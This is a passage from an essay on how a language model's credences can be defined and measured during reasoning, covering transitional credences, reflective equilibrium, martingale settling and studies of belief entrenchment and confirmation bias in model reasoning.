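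In one of Staffel's cases, a murderer plants evidence to frame Fred. Detective Fletcher examines it and becomes 90% confident that Fred is guilty. Then, without gathering any new evidence, she notices that some details don't fit, and her confidence drops to 2%. In another case, a logic student, Una, must say whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever its parts stand for. She starts at 50% confidence, reaches 80% after writing out a truth table, and becomes virtually certain after checking the result with a proof. In a second version, time runs out before she can do the proof, and she writes "tautology" based on her 80% confidence.

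People readily act on a terminal credence, assert it, and adjust related opinions to fit it, but they tend to use a transitional credence only within the deliberation and to hedge if asked about it. If someone questioned Fletcher early on, she would more naturally say that she hasn't worked it out yet than that Fred is probably the killer.

Are transitional credences already real credences, then? Staffel thinks so. Both kinds run from certainty that a claim is true to certainty that it is false, and both express how likely the person takes the claim to be. Suppose someone finishes at 0.7, later suspects a mistake and reopens the question. It would be odd to say that she has exchanged one kind of mental state for another. She has kept the same 0.7, which now has a different role. (The description of Staffel's later book, *Unfinished business*, does speak of a new type of attitude, but the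 argument about the 0.7 still seems right.)

Transitional credences can also be irrational, which would make little sense if they were just noise in the process of forming an opinion. For example, if Fletcher gives Fred's guilt 2% on first seeing the planted evidence because her policy is to infer the opposite of whatever the evidence suggests, her credence is absurd at that stage, even though she would reach the same number after careful thought.

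This counts against defining credence as the settled point. The invented model's credence of 0.86 in "391 is prime" after trying 13 is as real as its credence of 0.01 at the end. The settled point may still work as a definition of outright belief. Staffel works with the philosopher Jane Friedman's view that an outright belief settles a question, so it is incoherent to believe an answer while still inquiring into the question. On that view, a model could have credences throughout a trace but an outright belief only once it closes the question.

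A person can close a question, though, without reaching an answer that would never change. Staffel tentatively proposes that a deliberation ends when the person has completed her procedure. Two students can both be 80% confident after the same truth table, even though one has finished deliberating and the other is about to check her work. By this standard, a run that stops after trying 13 ends with a terminal credence of 0.86, even though trying 17 would have reversed it. Staffel's account therefore treats the natural stop as the end of deliberation, provided that the model has finished its procedure. A forced answer is more like Una's exam, because the model must act on a credence that may still be transitional.

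A conclusion can also become provisional again when someone learns that she might have made a mistake, even if her reasoning was flawless. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel describes two friends who work out their shares of a lunch bill. Claire gets $25 and Mallory gets $27. Claire is right, but once they compare answers she has good reason to suspect her arithmetic. Staffel argues that Claire's answer is then no longer justified as a conclusion, though she can still justifiably hold some confidence in it while she recalculates.

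Staffel considers the objection that the whole distinction fails because reasoning creates evidence. Una's truth table would then be new evidence, and her 80% would be the right conclusion from the evidence she had at the time. Every credence would be terminal at the moment it was held. Staffel replies that this erases the difference between having evidence and seeing what it shows. Fletcher could no longer truthfully say that the evidence had never really pointed to Fred. The objection has a little more force for language models, because each step a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. But if a model writes that 13 doesn't divide 391, that was already true before the model wrote it.

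### End points that depend on where one starts

Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how opinions might settle through reflection alone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun turned it into a computational model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). In their model, a topic is a fixed pool of sentences linked by valid arguments. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Her initial commitments, C₀, may contain contradictions she hasn't noticed.

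The model scores each pair of commitments and theory on three criteria. *Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments, *simplicity* favours theories whose few principles have many consequences, and *faithfulness* favours commitments that stay close to C₀. The person alternates between adjusting her theory to her commitments and her commitments to her theory until no adjustment improves the score. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish the equilibrium, which is the target, from the process meant to reach it.

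C₀ helps determine the score, so the end point can depend heavily on it. In an invented case much simpler than the formal model, two people are deciding which lies are wrong, and the only available theories are "all lies are wrong" and "only lies in court are wrong".

| Is it wrong to lie… | First person: start → end | Second person: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| to a would-be murderer? | no → yes | no → no |
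| about a surprise party? | yes → yes | no → no |
| on a job application? | yes → yes | yes → no |
| in court? | yes → yes | yes → yes |

The strict theory conflicts with one of the first person's judgments and the lenient theory with two, so she adopts the strict theory and changes the judgment that doesn't fit. For the second person the counts are reversed, so he adopts the lenient theory and also changes one judgment. They disagreed only about the surprise party at first, but now disagree about three of the four cases. Each has reasoned sensibly and settled on a theory that fits all their judgments, but neither has learned anything about lying that the other doesn't know.

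Something similar could happen to a model that writes a slightly different first paragraph on each run. Its reasoning might settle every time and still amplify the differences between those paragraphs. One therefore has to show both that a procedure has an end point and that different starts lead to the same one.

In an early experiment, Betz and Richardson (2022, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*) applied reflective equilibrium directly to language models. They trained small models from scratch on texts by simulated authors, written in an artificial language that could express only how items in a domain are ordered. Although each author was consistent, the models often weren't, because they had learned to believe each sentence roughly in proportion to how many authors held it, and majority views can contradict each other. For example, if three authors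 rank three items x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, two of the three put x before y, two put y before z, and two put z before x.

Betz and Richardson then had each model write out what followed from a few of its own beliefs, and trained it further on what it had written. As this training continued, the model's beliefs became less volatile and stopped moving away from where they had started. Models with more coherent initial beliefs moved less. The models were also overconfident at first. Their beliefs became much less definite early in the self-training, then gradually became more definite again.

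According to DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, the self-training substantially reduced the contradictions but did not remove them all. So a model's beliefs can stop changing while some of them still conflict. A companion study, which treated the beliefs as credences, found that models properly adjusted their other opinions to a newly acquired belief only after such self-training. These were tiny models from 2022 that used a toy language, and the self-training changed their weights, which a reasoning trace does not. Still, they are a clear example of a system whose opinions settled after it repeatedly read its own conclusions.

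### Settling without knowing it

Opinions may never settle, even when someone updates them perfectly. The essay *Reflective Bayesianism* gives the example of an observer who watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so if the observer starts undecided, the credence depends only on the lead of heads over tails. The observer is 97% confident in the second hypothesis when heads lead by five, and 3% confident when tails lead by five. In a long run of fair tosses, the lead keeps swinging from one side to the other, so the credence never settles. Yet the observer's own probabilities imply that it almost certainly will, because they assign zero probability to the coin being fair.

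Other procedures are sure to settle on an answer but don't show when they have done so. In 1965 the logicians E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently published studies of procedures that may change their answer only finitely many times. Such a procedure takes a question x and uses an ordinary program to compute a guess g(x, t) at each stage t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The official answer is the guess that the procedure eventually settles on.

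This small relaxation makes new problems solvable. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program, but a procedure of the Gold–Putnam kind can. It runs the given program one step at a time, guesses "never halts" for as long as the program is running, and switches to "halts" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once, and it is right from the beginning unless the program stops, in which case it is right from then on.

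Suppose someone had a computable rule that checked these guesses and always signaled, at some stage, that the current one was final, and was never wrong. They could then decide whether any given program halts by running the guessing procedure and the rule side by side, waiting for the signal, and reading off the guess. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the rule can't exist. For the same reason, no formula can calculate in advance how many steps to wait.

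The guess can't change once it is "halts", but "never halts" may or may not be final, and watching it stay the same for longer doesn't settle which. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, for every n greater than 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Suppose a program checks this for 2, then 3, and so on, and halts at the first failure. The guess about this program would remain "never halts" through more than 900 million successful checks, until the first failure at 906,150,257. This is the same kind of plateau as in the 391 example, on a larger scale.

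### Credences that converge

The halting procedure gives yes-or-no answers, but a similar limit applies to credences. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. Each probability serves as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. The one condition on these prices is that no trader can make unlimited profits from them by using a reasonably fast strategy while risking no more than a fixed amount.

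It follows that every credence converges. If the price of some statement kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining at least 0.2 each time. The gains would have no limit, which the condition forbids. The credence tends to 1 for a provable statement, to 0 for a refutable one, and to a value strictly between 0 and 1 for a statement that the program's axioms can neither prove nor refute.

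This is probably the nearest thing in mathematics to the proposal that belief is where reasoning stops changing. Each statement has a limiting credence, even if the reasoner will never prove or refute it. But in general, neither the reasoner nor anyone else can compute a bound on how long a credence will take to come close to its limit. With such a bound, one could run the reasoner's program for long enough, round the credence to "yes" or "no", and get a "yes" for every provable statement of arithmetic and a "no" for every refutable one. Logicians have shown that no program can do that.

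Garrabrant and colleagues also treat the credences on the way to the limit as real, and much of their work concerns how good those credences are. The program can learn to give sensible probabilities to a series of similar statements well before it can prove or refute each one. These intermediate credences are the useful ones, since nobody can consult the limit.

### Models with a finite context

The halting argument concerns procedures that can run forever with unlimited memory. A language model on its own is not such a procedure, because it can read at most a fixed number of tokens at a time, called its context window. If reasoning has to end when the window is full, one could find where a trace settles by letting it run to that limit, although this would defeat the purpose of stopping early.

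Suppose instead that the model keeps going by dropping its oldest tokens as it adds new ones, and that it always picks the most likely next token. There are only finitely many ways to fill the window, so the model must eventually repeat one of them and then cycle forever. An observer who waited for the repeat would know for certain whether the answer had settled, so Turing's theorem doesn't rule out a perfect detector for such a model. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, there are 10^500,000 ways to fill the window, and in the worst case nobody could wait long enough to see a repeat.

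If a model can write notes to files and read them back, and its file storage is unlimited, then its memory is no longer bounded by its context window, and the halting argument applies to the whole system. Any real disk is finite, but that bound is too large to help in practice.

The argument excludes only a computable rule that always makes an announcement and is never wrong. A rule that sometimes makes no announcement can still be perfectly reliable, and one with a known error rate, like a statistical stopping rule, may be good enough.

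For some questions, knowing the subject gives us certainty that a record of answers can't, as the list of untried divisors did for 391.

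## Asking a model the same question until its answers settle

In research on language models, the work closest to the settled-point proposal uses only a record of a model's answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, SongEun Kim and colleagues have a model answer one multiple-choice question up to 100 times in a row. The model lists its answers, one letter per line, so each answer after the first can depend on the earlier ones. If the model's probabilities for the letters settle, the researchers call the value they settle at the model's "final" epistemic belief state.

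Statisticians call the underlying technique predictive resampling. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) start with some data and a rule for predicting the next observation. They draw an imaginary observation from the rule, add it to the data, and repeat until they have a complete imaginary population, from which they compute whatever they wanted to know. Each run of this procedure gives a different result, and the spread of results shows how much uncertainty remains because most of the population is missing. When the order of the observations doesn't matter, this spread matches the one from ordinary Bayesian statistics. Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, trace the argument to a 1949 paper by the mathematician Joseph Doob.

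Kim and colleagues call their version prompted predictive resampling. It starts with a question and some instructions but no data, so every "observation" is a letter the model wrote itself.

### The martingale property and why it forces settling

Let θ_n stand for the probabilities that the model gives to the options for its next answer, after it has written n answers. The list has the martingale property if

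E[θ_(n+k) | the first n answers] = θ_n for every n and k

where E means the average over all the ways the list could continue, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose there are two options and the model's probability for A is 0.60. Writing A would raise it to 0.64, and writing B would lower it to 0.54. The average is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.60, so the property holds at this step. If writing B lowered the probability only to 0.59, the average would be 0.62, and we could predict that the probability would drift towards A. The property means that, given the letters so far, the model is as likely to write A fifty lines from now as on the next line.

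Doob proved that a probability with this property must settle. The reason resembles the trading argument for logical induction. If the probability is again a price, a trader who buys below 0.4 and sells above 0.6 gains at least 0.2 on each completed trade and can lose at most 0.4 on a final purchase that is never sold. But the martingale property makes every bet fair, so the trader's average profit is zero. The average number of completed trades therefore can't exceed 0.4 / 0.2, or two, however long the list grows. This means the price can't keep swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, and the same is true of any other two levels, however close together.

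Doob's theorem guarantees that each run settles on a value, θ_∞, with probability 1, but it doesn't guarantee that different runs settle on the same value. Fong, Holmes and Walker call the distribution of θ_∞ across runs the martingale posterior.

### Five answers of drift

Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday matters. They averaged each option's probability over many independent lists of answers. The averages changed markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Two OLMo 3 models, one four times as large as the Llama model, showed a similar early drift.

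The model is instructed to decide on a probability for each option and then write independent random draws, ignoring its earlier answers. If it did this perfectly, θ_n would be the same on every line. The drift therefore shows that earlier letters were affecting later ones despite the instructions.

Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average doesn't prove the martingale property. If half of the lists alternated between 0.4 and 0.6 starting at 0.4, and the other half started at 0.6, the average would be 0.5 on every line, yet each list would be predictable and none would settle. So they also took particular openings of up to eight letters and compared the model's prediction for the next line with its predictions for later ones. The gap between these predictions shrank too as the lists grew. This is better evidence, though it covers only short openings and looks about ten lines ahead.

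Two methods reduced the drift. One is to ask the question in the ordinary way first, in separate conversations, and put the resulting "seed answers" at the top of the list. The other is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further. This training moves the model's prediction for an earlier line towards its prediction for a later line, which is held fixed. Fine-tuning reduced the drift more than seeding did, and using both reduced it most.

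The accuracy figures for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA are more surprising. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Source of the answer | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| List with no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| List with one seed | 74.0% | 0.152 |
| List with five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 |
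| Ordinary question, asked once | 78.0% | 0.107 |

Without intervention, the list favoured the right answer only half the time on questions where the model got 78% right when asked once. The list also did worse than a single reply on science exam questions (62.6% against 80.5%) and on a general-knowledge test (46.0% against 61.2%). Drift may not explain the whole gap, because the list and the ordinary question use different prompts. But anyone who thinks the settled list reveals what the model really thinks has to explain why it was so much less accurate than the first reply.

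Kim and colleagues argue that seeding doesn't change the average settled value and only helps the model reach it sooner. This would follow if the seeds were the answers the model would have written at the top of its own list. But the seeds come from a different prompt, and a jump from 50% to 78% can't happen if the average settled value stays the same. The list seems to settle in different places depending on how it begins, much as the end point of reflective equilibrium depends on a person's initial commitments.

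Fine-tuning changes the beginning to agree with the later lines, so it can't show that the original model held the later view all along. The researchers also report the fine-tuned model's accuracy only with seeds in place.

Five seeds gave a larger calibration error than no seeds on CommonsenseQA, but a smaller one on the other two tests. Kim and colleagues accept that satisfying the martingale property doesn't guarantee good calibration. A model that always gave each of five options a probability of 20% would satisfy it. Good calibration doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. On the general-knowledge test, the smaller OLMo model had its lowest calibration error, 0.094, with unseeded lists, which also gave its lowest accuracy, 44.0%.

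### If the property holds

The settled-point proposal faces a dilemma here, because it runs into trouble whether or not the martingale property holds.

If it holds, then θ_n equals the expected value of θ_∞ given the answers so far, as Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. At n = 0, the model's probabilities before it has written anything already equal the average of the values it might settle on. We could therefore measure the model's belief at the start if we define it as the average settled credence. Defining it as the settled credence of a single run requires waiting for that run to settle, and another run may give a different number.

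An urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s shows how different. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Let the share of red balls play the part of the credence. If r of the N balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is

(r/N) × (r + 1)/(N + 1) + ((N − r)/N) × r/(N + 1) = r/N

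which is the present share, so the martingale property holds exactly.

Every run therefore settles. But if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, all final shares between 0 and 1 are equally likely (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). The average final share is 0.5, yet only a tenth of runs settle within 0.05 of it, and half settle below 0.25 or above 0.75. Where a run settles depends mostly on the early draws. If the first three are red, which happens a quarter of the time, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, and the expected final share of red is already 0.8. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, no single draw can change the share by as much as 0.001.

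Someone who watched one run would see the share wander, slow down and stop near, say, 0.83, and might naturally suppose that the urn had this value from the beginning. The draws would even support this statistically, because they are indistinguishable from tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. Franchini (2025) explains in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that a forecaster who knows nothing about a coin will assign exactly the urn's probabilities if they start with a count of one for heads and one for tails and add one to the matching count after each toss.

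The forecaster can learn about the coin's bias because the coin had it before anyone tossed it. A model that answers its own question has no such outside source to learn from. If its list of answers behaved like Pólya's urn and settled at 83% A, that figure would mostly depend on which letters the model happened to write early on.

If the martingale property holds and every run settles at the same value, the probability never changes during a run. The property requires θ_n to equal the expected value of the limit, given what the model has written so far. If the limit is always 0.83, that expected value is 0.83 on every line, and so is θ_n.

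I think the best reply is to treat the whole spread of settled values as the belief. The spread is useful, but it measures how stable a belief is, and the belief itself is still the number at the start. For example, two models might both start at 0.5, with one staying there on every run while the other ends up anywhere from 0 to 1. They start with the same credence, but the first holds it more firmly. Falck and colleagues similarly value the martingale property because it separates uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that would remain.

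### If the property fails

When the martingale property fails, a model's present credence can differ from its expected limit, so letting its answers settle may add something, though it may be the wrong thing.

Where a process settles can depend heavily on how it responds to its own record, as urns show. Franchini explains that the share of red can settle only where the new balls have, on average, the same mix as the urn. Every mix in Pólya's urn meets this condition, so a run can settle anywhere. Pemantle discusses two other kinds of urn that break the martingale property. Each urn in the table starts with one red ball and one blue ball.

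| Rule after each draw | Where the share of red settles |
|---|---|
| Add one ball of the colour drawn | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Add two balls of the colour drawn and one of the other | always 0.5 |
| Draw three times, putting the ball back each time, and add one ball of the majority colour | 0 or 1, never 0.5 |

The urn with the two-to-one rule would pass the tests of existence and sameness across runs. But its share of red balls settles at 0.5 even if it starts with nine red balls and one blue, and Pemantle notes that this would happen even if the rule added 1,000 balls of the colour drawn for each ball of the other. The final share depends on the rule for adding balls, not on what the urn contained at the start. With the majority rule, a run can end at complete certainty because of a few lucky draws.

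Kim and colleagues suggest a similar feedback in their lists, in which the model gauges how uncertain it is from the earlier letters, and this steadies the later ones. If that is right, a stable list shows only that the letters already written lead the model to write more in about the same proportions, which may not match anything it believed before it began.

So someone has to decide whether a given drift reflects insight or bias. In the 391 example it reflects insight, because most runs find the factors, and it would be unreasonable to prefer the starting credence of 0.70 just because it came first.

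Falck and colleagues study a case in which the drift is bias. They imagine a drug trial with 100 patients in which 50 results are in, and a company that has a language model invent the other 50. The invented results add no information about the drug, so inventing them shouldn't change the model's predictions on average. If it does, the model has produced knowledge from nothing, which they call an introspective hallucination. They found such shifts in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most of the models met this standard when they invented 25 more, but failures became more frequent when they invented 100. Kim's lists showed the reverse pattern, with the trouble coming early, so a list that has settled on one task gives little assurance about another task.

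Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, found drift that may be a bit of both. They asked eight models the same question 30 times in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier replies, and once in each of 30 separate conversations. Their score for an answer is its share in the separate conversations minus its share in the single one. If the martingale property held, this score would average zero. But on hard questions, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 68% in separate conversations to 39% in the single one. On easy questions it hardly changed. The drop on hard questions is the opposite of what happens in Pólya's urn, where drawing a red ball makes the next one more likely to be red.

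Vo and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the first answer was biased, and they have some evidence. Using the score to help decide which of a model's answers to accept made those decisions 2.9 percentage points more accurate on common benchmarks. But the same model also spread out its answers when asked to choose at random, where there is no correct answer to believe, and its favourite answer fell from 77% to 29%. People who hear the same question again often assume that their last answer wasn't wanted. A model trained on human conversation may respond the same way, so part of the drift may be a reaction to being asked again.

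A defender of the proposal could decline to judge the drift and say that the model believes whatever its list settles on, since the definition allows false beliefs. On Kim's figures, Llama-3.1-8B would then give the right answer when asked but believe something else on at least 28 of every 100 CommonsenseQA questions. An honesty test that compared statements with settled beliefs would show a mismatch each time, and might count some of the model's correct answers as lies. That seems a serious drawback, even if it keeps the definition simple.

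### From lists of letters to reasoning

The model does no reasoning between the answers in Kim's lists. Each new line adds one letter, while a step of reasoning can add a fact, such as that 17 divides 391. The experiment therefore doesn't show how soon a reasoning trace settles on an answer, or whether that answer is better than the one it started with.

The lists also measure something slightly different from belief. In a list, θ_∞ is the long-run share of each letter, and every line is evidence about that share, just as every coin toss is evidence about the coin's bias. But a question with one right answer has no long-run share to estimate. If a list settles at 60% A, it isn't obvious that the model is 60% confident in A, even though the instructions ask it to write letters in proportion to its confidence.

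Kim and colleagues also tried something closer to reasoning. They had the largest of their models, OLMo-3.1-32B, write a series of worked solutions to school mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. They turned each solution into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaged the vectors at each position in the series over many runs. The averages at nearby positions were more alike later in the series than earlier. This may mean that the model's view of the problem was settling, or just that its solutions were becoming more uniform in style. Each solution was also meant to be a fresh attempt, so the series is more like several separate reasoning traces than one continuous trace.

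The mathematics applies here much better than the experiment does, because it makes no assumption about what happens between steps. Resampled credences have the martingale property by construction, so the first half of the dilemma always applies to the proposal when someone uses them to measure belief. In the 391 example, the resampled credence in "prime" starts at about 0.10 and ends at 0 in nine runs out of ten and at 1 in the other. The starting credence already gives the average of these end points, although the end point itself varies from run to run.

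Forced-answer credences are under no such constraint, so the proposal is more plausible for them. On a single question with a fixed answer, good reasoning ought to break the martingale property. If a model starts with a credence of 0.70 that 391 is prime and usually finds the factors, its credence will drift down, and anyone who has seen a few runs can predict this.

Looking at many questions, however, can help researchers distinguish insight from bias. Suppose a model gives each of ten numbers a 0.70 credence of being prime, and seven of them are. If the model works out each case correctly, seven credences rise to 1 and three fall to 0, so the average is still 0.70. Each credence has moved a long way, but nobody could have predicted the direction from the starting number. If the average rises to 0.85 instead, the reasoning has pushed the model towards "prime" more often than the facts warrant.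 If the starting credences were badly calibrated, a change in the average might be a correction, so researchers need the right answers to be sure. Still, they can use this method to look for biased drift in real reasoning, and they have found some.

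## Reasoning that drifts towards its first view

Researchers have looked for reasoning that drifts towards the side a model already favours, which Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu, Hirokazu Shirado and Maarten Sap call belief entrenchment in *Martingale Score*. Over many questions, an entrenched model's high starting credences tend to rise and its low ones tend to fall. Its starting credences therefore predict which way it will move, which violates the martingale property.

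He and colleagues measure the effect by fitting a straight line:

change in credence = M × starting credence + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. If it is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, then on average a credence of 0.80 rises by 0.03, one of 0.20 falls by 0.03, and one of 0.50 doesn't change. A negative slope would mean that high credences tend to fall relative to low ones. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it also works for questions of opinion.

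### Six models and a judge

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 on three kinds of question. The first kind were forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket about events after the models' training data ended. The second kind came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite counterarguments. For the third kind, the model played the official who decides whether a conference accepts a paper, based on its abstract and reviews.

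Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. In both cases, it received no special instructions, a prompt to bear in mind that it might be wrong, or a prompt to argue only for what it already believed. There were 54 set-ups for reasoning alone and 54 for debate, each with more than 100 questions.

The credences came from a judge, GPT-4o, rather than from forced answers. GPT-4o read the question and the reasoning and gave a probability for each step, so the slopes are per step.

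When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups, and 48 of those slopes were statistically significant. Surprisingly, the three exceptions all came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief.

| Average slope per step | Reasoning alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.143 |

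The average slope of 0.086 for paper review is calculated with the three negative slopes counted as positive. With their signs restored, the average is 0.057. Either way, the drift is weakest in forecasting, where the questions have definite answers.

He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. That fits the forecasting results, where 12 of the 18 debate slopes were negative and none was significant. In paper review, however, the debate slopes were larger than those for reasoning alone. Telling the models that they might be wrong barely changed the average slope, which was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with none.

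More entrenched models tended to make worse forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 0.50 scores 0.25. For models reasoning alone about forecasts, the fitted trend gave a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. On this trend, even mildly entrenched models did worse than they would have by always forecasting 0.50.

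The link remained after He and colleagues controlled for differences between models, prompts, domains and methods of reasoning. This doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors, because a model that handles a question badly might both drift towards its first view and forecast poorly. He and colleagues found no convincing link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as a standard of truth.

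### What a constant slope would do

A slope of 0.1 sounds small, but it applies at every step. As an illustration, suppose that it never changes and that the neutral point, where credences stay put, is 0.50. The distance from 0.50 then grows by a tenth each time:

c_t = 0.5 + (c_0 − 0.5) × 1.1^t

A credence of 0.60 becomes 0.61 after one step and about 0.76 after ten, and it reaches 1 after about seventeen. A credence of 0.40 falls to 0 just as fast. A credence of exactly 0.50 would stay there, but even 0.51 would reach 1 in 42 steps, so the only stable credences are 0 and 1, whatever the evidence.

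A model like this would always have a settled point, but we would learn less from it than from the model's starting credence. Claims that started at 0.55 and 0.95 would both end at 1, so the settled point would show only which side of 0.50 the model started on.

The drift would also make forecasts less accurate. Suppose that events the model puts at 0.60 happen 60% of the time. Those forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.24. If they drift to 0.76 without any new information, the expected score rises to about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.50.

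Real traces won't follow the formula this neatly, because the slope is an average, individual steps scatter around it, and a good argument can move a credence back across 0.50. The reasoning in the study was also short. A second judge that rescored part of the data gave 24,921 scores for 3,834 problems, or between six and seven per problem. Over six steps, a credence of 0.60 would reach 0.68 with a slope of 0.1, and only 0.62 with the forecasting average of 0.037. A credence would reach certainty only if the drift continued through much longer traces.

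### Does a positive slope mean entrenchment?

A positive slope shows that credences are spreading apart, but we also need the constant to tell whether the model is reinforcing its views. If the slope is 0.1 and the constant is zero, every credence rises by a tenth of itself. A claim at 0.20 then goes to 0.22, even though the model leaned towards thinking it false.

Good reasoning can also produce a positive slope if the starting credences are too close to 0.5. Suppose that 80% of the claims that start at 0.60 are true, but only 20% of those that start at 0.40. A model that worked out every case correctly would move the first group up to an average of 0.80 and the second down to an average of 0.20, giving a steep slope. The forecasting results count against this as the main explanation, because steeper slopes went with worse forecasts. But this may explain some of the drift on ChangeMyView,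 where nobody can check the answers.

Then there are errors in the scores. Suppose the judge gives a step 0.65 when the correct reading is 0.60. If its next error is unrelated, the next score will be back at 0.60 on average, which looks like a high credence falling. Random errors therefore push the slope down. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out by how much. For a rational reasoner, whose true slope is zero, the measured slope tends towards

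−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true credences and σ² is the variance of the errors. If the credences have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors one of 0.05, this comes to −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. With errors of that size, a measured slope of 0.037 would mean a true slope of about 0.10. Random noise can't explain the positive slopes, then, and it may even have hidden some of the drift.

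Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the score from one step earlier in place of the starting credence. If errors at different steps are unrelated, the error in that earlier score can't create a false link, because it doesn't affect the change being measured. On a simulated rational reasoner with noisy scores, the original method gave a slope of −0.035 and the corrected one gave 0.002.

The errors of a judge that reads a whole trace are probably related, since a misreading of the second step is likely to affect its score for the third. What such an error does depends on its form:

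- If the judge scores some traces too high throughout and others too low, it still gets the changes right, and the slope is merely pulled towards zero.
- If it exaggerates every credence's distance from 0.50 by the same factor, the slope stays the same.
- If it exaggerates more as the text piles up, by a further 10% at each step, even a perfectly rational reasoner gets a slope of 0.1.

Only the last of these could produce the main result by itself. It is plausible because a long argument for one side can impress a reader more than it should.

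Hindsight could have the same effect. The judge received all the steps together, though it was instructed to score each one using only the text up to that point. Suppose every claim starts at 0.50, and reasoning then unpredictably moves half of them to 0.70 and half to 0.30. If the endings slightly influence the judge's scores, it might score the starts at 0.52 for the claims that rise and 0.48 for those that fall, which would make the slope positive.

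He and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against three other models and two people. Its scores had correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with the other models' scores, and of 0.72 and 0.88 with those of the two people, who each scored about 20 problems. This agreement shows that the scores aren't arbitrary, but it can't rule out a shared bias, because readers who are all swayed by length will agree with one another.

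The scores may also represent the judge's credence rather than that of the model doing the reasoning. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to give its own opinion as an independent observer, and it gave its first score for a blank step, before it had considered any reasoning. That first score reflects GPT-4o's view of the question, even when DeepSeek or Llama wrote the reasoning. The study is therefore good evidence that traces become steadily more persuasive in the direction they began, but weaker evidence about the credences of the models that wrote them. Forcing those models to answer after each step would test their credences more directly.

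### Confirmation bias in the model's own probabilities

In a second study, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) avoid part of this problem by measuring the starting belief from the model itself. They gave multiple-choice questions to three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They treated the probabilities each model gave to the options before reasoning as its belief, and used the entropy of those probabilities to measure how weak the belief was.

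They then split reasoning into two stages, writing the argument and using it to answer. They had four stronger models vote on which option each argument supported.

Strong initial beliefs affected both the reasoning and the final answer. On everyday-knowledge questions, Mistral-7B wrote shorter arguments when it began with a strong belief. It argued more for the option it chose and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others, and its arguments were more likely to support its initial answer. The quality of the argument also made less difference to its final answer. When it started out confidently wrong, its final answer was usually wrong too.

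Wan and colleagues also had models answer questions using each other's arguments. They picked cases where the argument contained enough to answer the question but contradicted the first choice of the model reading it. On everyday-knowledge questions, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's argument 50% of the time when its own belief was strong, 64% when it was moderate and 78% when it was weak. When Mistral-7B read OLMo2-7B's arguments, the figures were 51%, 72% and 83%.

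Resistance of this kind can be rational. Suppose an argument should multiply the odds of an answer by four. Someone whose credence in that answer was 0.40 should move to 0.73 and change their mind, while someone who started at 0.05 should move only to 0.17 and keep their original view. The resistance is a fault only if the model's initial confidence was unjustified.

The one-sided arguments are harder to excuse. A model that leaves out the case against its first choice is selecting its own evidence, and if it doesn't correct for that selection in later steps, it will be too confident. This would produce the kind of drift He and colleagues describe.

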